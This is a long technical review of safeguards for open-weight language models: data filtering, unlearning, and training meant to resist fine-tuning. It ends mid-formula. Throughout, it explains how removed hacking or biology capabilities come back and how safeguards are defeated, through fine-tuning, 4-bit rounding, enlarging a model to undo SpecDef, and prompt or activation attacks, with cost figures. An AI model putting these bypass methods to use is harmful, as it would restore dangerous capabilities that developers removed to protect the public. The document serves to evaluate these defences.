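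AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. It did not need to do this with K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks. In July, the institutes had similarly found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks. So in these tests, the missing security data was the only protection that came with the K3.1 Pro weights.

Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts cost about as much, an attacker with the same success rates would spend around $140 per success on the first range and $420 on the harder version. Failed attempts may cost more, because a model that never reaches its goal can keep working until its budget runs out.

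AISI did not compare K3.1 Pro with the version that had kept its security data, so its results show how capable the published model is, not how much the removal helped. AISI also tested attacks on a company network rather than exploit development, which is what Moonshot measured. Attacking a network mostly involves finding passwords, spotting badly configured machines and moving from one to the next. Much of that is ordinary system administration, so removing security data may have even less effect on this skill.

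The timing is also rough evidence that Moonshot's removal did not noticeably delay the release of open-weight models with this level of ability. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks. K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, near the short end of that range.

### Would earlier or broader removal do better?

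Removing the data earlier would probably reduce hacking skill more. The *Deep Ignorance* models never learned the excluded biology, whereas Moonshot began with a model that could already solve a third of its exploit tasks, so removing data from the later stages could hardly have brought the score below that. To test full removal, a developer would have to filter the pretraining data, retrain from scratch, and then give the new model the same coding practice.

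That experiment is expensive and hard to do on a small scale. Roland and colleagues' removable cybersecurity module shows that a developer can separate text about security from other text, but their model was far too small to attack a network. The worry is that a model that programs well can work out how to hack on its own, and only testing such a model can show whether this happens.

Developers could go beyond material labelled as security and also remove some of the programming knowledge that exploits rely on, such as how programs manage memory. This would do more to limit hacking, but it would also make the model worse at writing operating systems, web browsers and other software that has to be fast and secure. Developers could publish such a model for people who build websites or analyse data, though many programmers would prefer a competing model that kept this knowledge.

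The other unknown is whether fine-tuning would restore the hacking skill that was removed, which Moonshot did not say in its post. This hardly matters for K3.1 Pro, since there are fewer than ten points to restore. It would matter a great deal for a model whose developer had removed hacking skill more thoroughly, because someone who downloaded the weights could try to teach the skill through practice, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The better the model was at ordinary programming, the less practice it would probably need.

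## Can a dangerous capability be removed from a finished model?

Developers usually find out how dangerous a model is by testing it, and many of those tests need a finished model. By then, filtering the training data helps only if the developer retrains the model from scratch, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Unlearning is meant to be a cheaper alternative. The developer changes the finished model's weights to remove particular knowledge or a particular skill, hoping to get roughly the model that filtering would have produced.

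### Scrambling the model's internal signals

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the questions that O'Brien and colleagues later used to test filtering. It also introduced an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Newer methods have outperformed RMU, but researchers still use it as a standard comparison.

When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU scrambles these activations when the text is dangerous and leaves them alone otherwise. The developer collects some text on the dangerous subject and some harmless text, chooses one layer, and trains the model to make the following quantity as small as possible:

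L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens *t* of the dangerous text

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens *t* of the harmless text

h(t) is the list of activations the edited model produces for token t at the chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the list the original model produces. The squared double bars mean the squared distance between two lists. The developer picks a random direction u and a size c at the start and keeps both fixed.

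L_forget shrinks as the activations for dangerous text move towards c·u, a strong signal that carries no information about the text, so the later layers can do little with it. L_retain shrinks as the activations for harmless text return to their original values, and α sets the weight of this term. Li and colleagues adjusted only the chosen layer and the two before it, using at most 500 batches of text. They found that making the activations abnormally large made the method effective, and that their direction hardly mattered.

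On a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut the score on the dangerous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. The score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by one point, to 57.1%. The damage was concentrated in neighbouring subjects, with scores falling from 52.4% to 25.9% in introductory virology and from 65% to 45% in computer security. The harmless text used in training came from Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects, so the training did not separate ordinary virology from the dangerous kind.

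Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models, whose developers can apply it just before deployment. When the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on text about hacking, its score on the hacking questions recovered. They wrote that RMU does not reduce the risks from openly published models.

Another family of methods trains the model to give dangerous text a lower probability, without targeting its activations directly. The simplest version, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. It has no natural stopping point, so the weights keep moving after the model has lost the text, and soon the model produces gibberish on every subject. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, slowed this collapse with a different loss, known as NPO:

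L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

In this formula, p is the probability the edited model gives to a piece of dangerous text, p₀ is the probability the original gave it, and β is a positive constant. Once p is far below p₀, the fraction and the logarithm are both close to zero, so text the model has already forgotten barely affects the weights. With NPO and some training on the material to keep, a model could forget half of a set of 200 invented authors and remain usable. Earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth of them.

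### Hiding knowledge or deleting it

A model may score low after unlearning because the knowledge is gone from its weights, or because the knowledge is still there but the model no longer uses it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explain the difference with the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Suppose the year had been 1949, and a developer had trained a model on that and then unlearned it. If unlearning deletes the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights whether the model had originally learned 1948 or 1949. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the weights and the year would be zero.

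Deeb and Roger devised an indirect test of whether unlearning removes facts from a large model, since nobody can check this directly. They took facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked about the rest. A model that had lost the remaining facts should still get them wrong, because the fine-tuning would not have taught it the answers.

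Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters: RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on false answers. Whenever the unlearning left other abilities largely intact, fine-tuning brought the model back to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original reached after the same fine-tuning. Guessing accounts for some of that accuracy, since the questions had four options. But a model fine-tuned on invented birthdays scored only 31.2% on other birthdays it had never seen, so the fine-tuning itself adds very little, and most of the knowledge was still in the weights after unlearning.

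An attacker may need only some of the hidden facts to restore the rest, because training on those can bring back the others. This is a serious disadvantage compared with filtering, where an attacker has to supply every missing fact.

Facts that a model learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate for invented birthdays taught this way was below 35%. Tests on facts that researchers added, like the 200 invented authors, may therefore overstate how reliably unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

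Asking in a different way can also expose hidden knowledge, without any fine-tuning. Proud and Fram's geography models had only learned to refuse direct questions and could still pick out the true answer. The researchers also applied RMU to geography facts in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their deepest edits made the models much worse at ranking the true answer as the most likely completion of a sentence. But when the researchers asked about each candidate answer in a separate yes-or-no question, the models gave the true answer the highest probability of "yes" for every fact tested. All 24 versions of the edit also harmed other abilities more than the researchers allowed.

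Proud and Fram's experiments with invented facts about film directors support the same conclusion, though less strongly. After they removed the refusals from five defended models, the models named the right director in 0% to 46% of cases, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. The same five models still ranked the right director first among four in 94% to 99% of cases. But Proud and Fram kept only attacks that left this ranking above 90%, and they used different questions to test naming and ranking, so the size of the gap between the two results means little.

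*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split for hacking. Its method cut a 4-billion-parameter model's compliance with open-ended dangerous requests by 91.4%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hacking fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. A developer who tested only with open-ended requests would have thought the knowledge was gone.

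### Removing a skill without its neighbours

Another problem arises when the skill to be removed overlaps with skills the developer wants to keep, as hacking does. Proud and Fram tried to remove Perl, but not Python or Bash, from an 8-billion-parameter model. They tested the model by having it write four programs for each of 33 Perl problems and running every program. Before any editing, about 94% of the programs worked.

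They first applied RMU to all 36 layers at once. In the run they followed most closely, the model's Perl got worse slowly for 367 steps, until 45.5% of its programs (60) worked. Six steps later, only 11.4% (15) did. Another method, RepNoise, pushes the activations for the target towards random noise. In all eight RepNoise runs, a large share of the remaining Perl ability disappeared in a single step.

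Such sudden drops make it hard to stop a run when the model has lost Perl but kept the other languages. Proud and Fram tried to stop five new all-layer runs automatically, but in three of them Bash fell further than they allowed before Perl reached its target. They then added Bash to the material the model was supposed to keep. Bash still broke before Perl in all five of the next runs, although these runs differed in other ways too.

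Developers also can't rely on the usual measure of progress, the probability that the model gives to correct answers. When this probability had fallen by the same set amount under both methods, RepNoise had destroyed 76% to 93% of the model's ability to write working Perl, while NPO had destroyed only 8% to 15%. A developer has to run the programs the model writes to find out what it can still do.

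Editing a single layer reduced Perl ability more gradually. In all five runs, the model reached a point where it had lost more than half its Perl ability while Python, Bash and general text stayed within the researchers' limits. Wider edits did so in at most two runs out of five. But after further training on just eight examples, all five models with single-layer edits regained at least half of what they had lost. Proud and Fram had also chosen the layer and the stopping points with hindsight, which a developer facing a new danger could not do.

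Film facts were easier to remove cleanly, perhaps because a fact about one director is less closely related to the rest of a model's knowledge than Perl is to Python. Every choice of layers worked in at least two of five runs.

Perl is a reasonable proxy for hacking in this respect. The geography facts are a weaker proxy for dangerous biology, because the capital of Canada appears in a huge number of training documents, and a laboratory finding that appears in only a few could be easier to remove. Experiments on such small models also can't show whether larger models would keep their knowledge of different subjects more separate or mix it further.

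Proud and Fram tried a limited set of attacks, but stronger ones could only have recovered more of the capability. They conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Finding the right part to edit

Damage to neighbouring skills would matter less if a developer could find the weights responsible for a capability and change only those. Proud and Fram tested four ways of doing this, and none clearly did better than editing the model without first locating those weights.

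One method splits a model's weights into components and looks for those responsible for a given fact. On a model with 67 million parameters and 34 facts, no setting worked. Weak edits left the fact in place, stronger ones damaged other knowledge, and different facts sometimes led to the same components. A related method, tested on film facts in a larger model, did somewhat better than deleting random components. It lowered accuracy from 90% to between 66% and 70% before other film facts began to suffer. The unlearning method RMU, used without any targeting, lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but how much harm it did at that depth was not checked.

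A third method, PISCES, identifies internal features that correspond to a concept, such as Harry Potter, and edits the weights linked to them. The edited models resisted relearning better than comparable RMU models, but so did several models in which Proud and Fram applied the same edit to randomly chosen features. The resistance may therefore have come from the type of edit rather than finding the right features.

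Finally, they reset the weights that represent individual names in the small model. The share of facts it could recall fell to 6%, then rose to between 77% and 82% when they copied in the corresponding weights from a similar model. The copied weights contained some of this knowledge themselves, since adding them to a model trained without the facts raised its recall from 3% to 60%. It is therefore unclear how much the reset had deleted. The method would rarely apply to modern models, because they usually break names into fragments that many words share. Of 307 names checked in the Qwen3 models, only one had its own token.

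*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its method, LOCUS, finds where a model processes a dangerous subject, then changes the weights in directions that matter little for other tasks. Across three families of models, it preserved about 95% of general ability and took about a thirty-fourth of the time needed to retrain all the weights. The paper describes the result as resistant to recovery but leaves permanent deletion as an open problem. The evaluation relies mainly on the WMDP questions, and the hacking result above shows that a method can perform very differently on multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests. LOCUS would need a test like the Perl one, with working programs and harmless related skills, before anyone could say it solves the problem Proud and Fram ran into.

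### When saving the model undoes the edit

Rounding can also undo gentle edits when the developer saves the model for publication, often at 16 or fewer bits per weight, down from 32 in training.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.012329 and unlearning adds 0.00001, making it 0.012339. The model's behaviour reflects this change during training, but the change is lost when the developer saves the model in bf16, a common 16-bit format. The bf16 values near this weight are about 0.000061 apart (0.012268, 0.012329 and 0.012390), so the software rounds the weight back to 0.012329. A change of 0.0001 would have survived, because 0.012429 rounds to 0.012451. In general, to survive rounding, a change to a bf16 weight has to exceed half the gap between neighbouring values, or roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight.

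In Proud and Fram's early Perl runs, unlearning reduced the log-probability of correct programs 2.3 to 7.2 times as much in the model being trained as in the saved 16-bit copy. Some of the difference may arise because the saved copy also did its calculations at lower precision.

Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, found an extreme case in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained a ternary model, whose published weights can take only three values, to solve school mathematics problems. It got 58.8% right before export and 0.8% after, because a conversion to bf16 during export had reversed nearly all of the newly added nonzero weights. Much of the loss was in the answer format. When they accepted the last number in each answer, whatever its format, the exported model got 47.1%. With larger training steps, the export made no detectable difference.

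Many people run models at 4 bits per weight to save memory, which leaves much wider gaps between the values a weight can take. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give an example in which the largest weight in a group is 200. The available values are then 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. If the original weights are spread evenly between these values, a change of 1 alters the rounded result for about 4% of weights at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits. As *QUAIL* (2026) also explains, an unlearned model can therefore be almost the same as the original once both are rounded.

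Zhang and colleagues tested whether rounding a model's weights restores knowledge, using models that were supposed to forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With forgetting methods designed to also preserve other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. A hobbyist who shrinks a model to fit a smaller computer could therefore restore the knowledge by accident.

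Larger changes survive rounding but can do more harm to the model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' attempts, a bigger and more targeted edit kept the novels forgotten at 4 bits, but the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1% to 0.2%. *KUDA* (2026) describes a newer method whose effect mostly survives at both 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4. Better methods may therefore solve the rounding problem, but they can't stop people from fine-tuning the weights.

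Rounding can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. When Proud and Fram used very gentle fine-tuning to restore Perl, about 82% of the recovery disappeared in the 16-bit version. With stronger fine-tuning, almost all of it remained. An evaluator who tried only gentle fine-tuning could mistake the effect of rounding for resistance to fine-tuning. Counting how many weights changed is also unreliable. In a separate experiment on removing refusals, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the weight changes but barely affected the models' behaviour.

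Evaluators therefore have to test the exact file the developer will publish, and repeat any attack on the version of the model people would run. They should also test the 4-bit versions others are likely to make.

### What might remove more

Sondej (2026) argues in *RepSelect* that unlearning is shallow because it mostly changes internal patterns shared by dangerous and harmless text. Changing these damages other abilities, and fine-tuning easily restores the patterns. RepSelect removes the most widely shared patterns from each update so that the update changes what is specific to the dangerous text. After an attacker retrained the model, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was still 4 to 40 times as large as that of five older methods, including RMU and NPO. This ratio could be large simply because the older methods had almost no lasting effect, so it doesn't show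 that little of the capability remained.

A more drastic remedy is to keep the unlearned model's behaviour and discard its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. A few steps of fine-tuning brought the capability back, because the old weights still contained it. Training a new model from random weights to imitate an unlearned one worked better. The new model learned the wanted behaviour without most of the hidden capability. But this uses much of the compute that unlearning would save, so as a compromise they also tried partly randomising the unlearned model's weights, then training it to imitate the model from before the randomisation. This made unlearning harder to reverse on the WMDP questions too.

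Proud and Fram plan to try something similar, with deeper edits followed by repair from a model trained on filtered data. They also suggest tying refusal to the computations that a dangerous task depends on, so that removing the refusal would damage the ability as well. A third idea is to disrupt the links between the steps of a long project and leave the individual facts alone. Building a weapon requires many steps in the right order, while a student or a doctor may need only one of the facts involved. They have not yet tested any of these ideas.

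Their last proposal is to build removable parts into the model during training, as gradient routing does. A developer would have to choose those parts before training, so this would not help if a finished model failed an evaluation for a danger nobody planned for.

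## Can a model be trained to resist being changed back?

A developer who can't remove a dangerous capability may still make it hard to restore. A little fine-tuning usually undoes both unlearning and refusal training, so several research groups have tried to change how a model responds to fine-tuning. They aim for a model that works normally for ordinary users, but that improves little or becomes useless when someone trains it for harm.

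Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) named this idea in *Self-Destructing Models*. They pointed out that people had already fine-tuned public models on hate speech or to generate abusive images, and argued that developers should make the weights as harmless as possible even for someone with full access. They tested whether their method, MLAC, could make it harder to fine-tune a language model to extract demographic information.

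*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen such defences and found two strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop harmful training from working. Self-destruction lets the training work but makes the model lose its general ability, so the attacker gets a model that no longer refuses but is useless.

### Rehearsing the attack

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced an anchoring defence called TAR, for "tampering attack resistance", which most later comparisons include. They began with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied a form of unlearning similar to RMU.

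They then ran 750 rounds of rehearsal. In each round they simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, and measured how far the dangerous capability had recovered. They used the result to adjust the original weights, so that the same attack would recover less next time. The same adjustment also pulled the model back towards its normal behaviour on harmless text. In slightly simplified notation:

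θ′ = attack(θ)

choose θ to minimise λ_TR · average of L_TR(θ′) over the attacks in A_train + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

L_retain(θ) = average of L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over harmless texts *x*

θ is the set of weights the developer will publish, and θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack. A_train is the set of attacks used in the rehearsals. L_TR is low when the attacked model still lacks useful knowledge of the dangerous subject. L_LM is the model's ordinary error in predicting text, and the squared term measures how far its internal activity *h* has moved from h₀, its activity before the rehearsals. The two λs set how much each goal counts. For biology, they were 4 for resistance and 1 for normal behaviour.

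The method runs one optimisation inside another. A simulated attacker trains the model to lower its error on dangerous text, and the developer chooses starting weights that make this attack work poorly. An exact calculation would have to trace how each starting weight influenced all 64 steps of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues approximated this by working out how the attacked weights should change and making the same change to the original weights.

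The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. MLAC had been designed to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, then quickly fell. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its guesses evenly over many possible next words. The simulated attacks then eventually failed at every step.

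They tested the finished models with 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on general-knowledge questions about other subjects. Scores after attack are averages over all the attacks.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Other subjects, undefended | Other subjects, TAR |
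|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the attacks, RMU had lost nearly all its effect, while TAR had kept most of its effect. But TAR lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks worked on 63.9% of harmful requests with TAR and 72.5% without it.

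Tamirisa and colleagues also found weaknesses that the averages don't show. TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those rehearsed in training. They showed that a developer can fix particular weaknesses, and expected later work to fix the rest.

### Adding noise and slowing training

Representation noising (RepNoise), which Proud and Fram used in their Perl experiments, was designed to defend against harmful fine-tuning. It is meant to make harmful questions produce only noise in every layer, leaving no structure for fine-tuning to strengthen. According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), RepNoise's creators reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

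Another family of defences reshapes the weights so that any further training converges slowly, meaning that it takes many more steps to reach a good result. Training is a bit like walking downhill in fog, where height is the model's error. If the ground curves gently, long steps are safe. If it curves sharply, a long step overshoots the valley and lands higher up the other side, so the walker has to take tiny steps. Under favourable conditions, the best method that uses only the slope of the ground needs about this many steps:

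*k* ≈ √(2*L*·*d*² / ε)

*L* measures the sharpest curvature, *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is the remaining error the attacker will accept. A developer can do little about *d*, because a pretrained model starts close to most goals. But raising *L* by a factor of a million multiplies the number of steps by a thousand. If *L* is large enough, the safe step becomes so small that it is lost to rounding.

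*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecDef, a defence built on this principle. SpecDef greatly magnifies part of what certain layers do to the signal and adds layers that cancel the magnification. The model's answers stay the same, but small changes to its weights can now have very large effects. Scores on ordinary tests changed by about one point at most. When the magnification was large enough, harmful fine-tuning made the models break down at every learning rate tested (how far the weights move at each step). This also worked on a model with 20 billion parameters.

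The same paper proves that the protection is limited. Under standard assumptions about how networks are built, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, the grids of numbers that connect one layer to the next. Rosati and colleagues show that someone who understands such a defence can always undo it by enlarging the model. If the defence has raised the key quantity in a layer to *M*, making the model about *k* times as large can reduce it to the *k*-th root of *M*. For example, roughly doubling the model's size can reduce a value of a million to a thousand, and tripling it can reduce that value to a hundred.

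The computing resources an attacker needs therefore grow much more slowly than the magnification the defender applies. In an experiment on a small model, undoing a magnification of 100,000 required a model about four times as large as the defended one. Undoing a magnification of 10 million required one about ten times as large, and each training step then took 7.5 seconds, up from 2.7. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a tenfold increase in size would be expensive, but it would cost far less than training the model from scratch.

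The proof covers every defence that works by slowing convergence, including ones nobody has invented yet, but not defences that work in other ways, such as leaving the knowledge out of training. Domenic Rosati, the paper's lead author, also led the work on RepNoise, so the criticism comes from within the field. According to the paper, defences that slow convergence are still useful where nobody is trying to defeat them, for instance to stop a business from removing safeguards by accident.

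Even there, SpecDef has serious drawbacks. It blocks further training on any subject, so a hospital could no longer adapt the model to its own records. Applying it to all layers also increased the small model's size from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might block only some kinds of training.

### How small changes altered the results

Qi and colleagues repeated the original test of RepNoise with the published model, code and settings, except that they put the training examples in a random order and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the same model without the defence. The original result fell within the range of outcomes, so it was genuine, but an attacker can run the attack several times and keep the most harmful copy.

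TAR had the same weakness. Some reruns of attacks from its own paper succeeded where the paper had reported failure. Results for both defences also changed with the fine-tuning software, minor settings, and the layout of the test questions.

The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. It thanks several of these researchers for useful discussions, including Peter Henderson, who had helped to start the field with self-destructing models.

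Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A tester can check that claim, and a buyer can see what it doesn't cover. By the same logic, a developer should say which kinds of tampering a model resists and for how long, rather than calling it tamper-resistant in general. That would make the claims more honest, but attackers could still use methods the claims don't cover.

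### Comparing defences on equal terms

Developers of defences have mostly tested their own work, each in a different way. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred. TamperBench is an attempt at a common test, covering nine kinds of tampering, including harmless customisation. Hossain and colleagues applied it to 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

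For each model and each kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general-knowledge test by more than a tenth. They set this limit because a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost most of its knowledge is of little use to an attacker. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how willing, specific and convincing they are.

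Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published with defences built in. The worst score without a defence was 0.88, and TAR lowered it by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

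Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine did the most damage on the Llama models, where general-knowledge scores fell from 38–46% to 7–9%. Average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

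Some of these defences were designed for milder threats and can work against them. When Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and mostly harmless data, Booster's score on one model dropped from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, where it controls the data and the length of training. Against the full-strength attack, no version of the two defences they tuned scored below 0.82.

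The comparison tests whether models keep refusing, so it doesn't cover models that never learned the dangerous material. It tested larger models only briefly and without defences, though those with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as small ones.

When Rosati and colleagues counted steps instead, TAR did somewhat better, but not by enough to matter much. At the fastest setting they tried, an undefended Llama model passed 60% on the dangerous biology questions after about 10 steps of fine-tuning. It took 23 steps with RMU and 66 with TAR. A model trained on strictly filtered data lasted 126 steps, but it was a different model, so the comparison isn't exact.

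A single number that combines safety and usefulness makes the trade-off easier to see. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, define it like this:

TRS(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

TRI = ∫ TRS(*t*) d*t*, from the start of the attack to its end

Safety is the share of dangerous biology questions the model gets wrong after *t* steps of fine-tuning, and capability is its average score on three general tests. Because the two are multiplied, a model scores badly if either one falls sharply. TRI integrates this product over the whole attack, so a defence that lasts 400 steps scores higher than one that fails after 50, even if the product is the same for both at the end.

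The model with TAR scored lowest of the eleven, at 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. An undefended Llama model of the same size scored 0.316. The TAR model's average safety score was high, at 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far fewer than it would have by guessing. It had probably stopped giving valid answers much of the time, so its low accuracy is weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge. The best defended model scored 0.321, but with only 100 questions per test, its lead over the undefended model could easily be due to chance.

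The recurring loss of usefulness probably occurs because, as in unlearning, dangerous and ordinary knowledge share many of the same weights. A defence that stops a model from relearning one subject will tend to damage its knowledge of related subjects too. This damage may also account for some of the resistance in these tests, since a less capable model gives less useful answers to harmful questions as well.

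### What happens when the attacker keeps going

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if an attacker trains for longer. They argue that all fifteen defences in their survey protect against only a limited kind of attack. Some keep the model safe as long as its weights or internal activity change only slightly. RepNoise removes the harmful patterns that exist when the developer applies it, but can't stop new ones from forming. TAR prepares the model for an attack of a certain length. Enough training takes the model outside the conditions the defence was built for.

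Self-destructing defences have a similar limit. The SEAM defence arranges the weights so that changes that improve harmful answers make useful ones worse. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary questions with a fixed error message. Both defences link harmful training to collapse at the time of release, but nothing maintains that link afterwards.

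To test this, they applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each defended model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

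The "all 72" result is less decisive than it sounds, because the smallest rise in harmfulness was only 0.022. A defence called VAA kept the harmfulness of one model, Zephyr, below 0.07 throughout, but it had already cut Zephyr's general score from 66% to about 43% before the attack began. On another model defended with VAA, harmfulness rose partway and general ability fell from 46% to 26%. A self-destruction defence is meant to cause this kind of collapse, although VAA was designed for anchoring. CTRAP is designed to cause such a collapse, but Zephyr's general score fell only from 57% to 50% with it, while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

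Each run used one random ordering of the data, and the experiments did not include TAR, RepNoise or SEAM. But the attack was very simple, and Zloczower and colleagues did not adapt it to each defence, so a skilled attacker would probably do better.

### Why resistance doesn't carry over

The attacks described so far all involve further training, but someone who holds the weights can also tamper with a model by manipulating its prompts or its internal activity as it runs. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested such attacks on three models, including one with a self-destructing safeguard. The attacks substantially increased harmful answers and took far fewer resources than fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, also found that simple methods without fine-tuning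 could get past TAR and SEAM, though TAR usually held up better.

This is less surprising given what each defence changes. TAR makes dangerous knowledge or behaviour hard to recover through the kinds of fine-tuning it rehearses against. SpecDef makes further training unstable but leaves the model's answers unchanged, so it does nothing against a clever prompt. Neither method guarantees that the underlying knowledge is gone. If it is still in the weights, blocking one way of reaching it is little evidence that the others are blocked.

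The mathematics of TAR has the same gap. Its training lowers the average recovery over A_train, a set of attacks the developer picks in advance. A safe release needs a low maximum recovery over A(B), the set of all attacks within the budget. A developer can add more attacks to A_train, but cannot list every attack people will think of after release. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers at least test prompts, internal activity and weights separately before publishing a model.

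Data filtering has an advantage here, because it doesn't depend on guessing how an attacker will try to reach the knowledge.

### Would more training help?

Researchers who develop these defences can reply that nobody has yet tried very hard. TAR's rehearsals came after pretraining, lasted 750 rounds and covered attacks of only 64 steps. Longer rehearsals with a wider range of attacks might give much stronger protection. There is a little evidence for this, since Tamirisa and colleagues managed to patch some gaps and Hossain and colleagues got better results from tuning.

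Zloczower and colleagues argue that the developer has to stop training the model at release, while an attacker can then keep training it for as long as they choose. A developer who trains a model against simulated 500-step attacks may face an attacker who runs 5,000 steps. Longer simulations also need more computing. Extending each simulated attack from 64 steps to 500 would take roughly eight times as much in every round, while the attacker has to run the real attack only once.

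That argument shows that a developer can't win by matching the attacker step for step, but it doesn't rule out a method in which a little extra work by the developer creates a lot of extra work for the attacker. The proof by Rosati and colleagues makes this unlikely for defences that only slow convergence, because the attacker's work grows so slowly. For other defences, these studies did not measure how resistance grows as the developer does more work.

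Developers could also build in resistance during pretraining, before dangerous and ordinary knowledge become so entangled. SafeLM, one of the three models in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, had safety measures in its pretraining and was still brittle. But it has only 1.7 billion parameters, and the attacks on it involved no training, so the result is little evidence of whether rehearsing attacks throughout pretraining would work. Testing that would be expensive and remains largely untried.

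## What does it cost to undo a safeguard, and how long would that cost protect?

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, but the number of steps doesn't show who can afford an attack. The longest attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models ran for 10,000 steps. Renting enough computing to run that many steps on a model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost roughly $200, or two cents a step. A model that could really help someone build a weapon would probably be much larger, so each step would cost more. But computing gets cheaper over time, and a published model stays available indefinitely.

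### A formula for the cost

A back-of-the-envelope model from the biosecurity field assumes that the circumvention cost follows a power law:

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)^k

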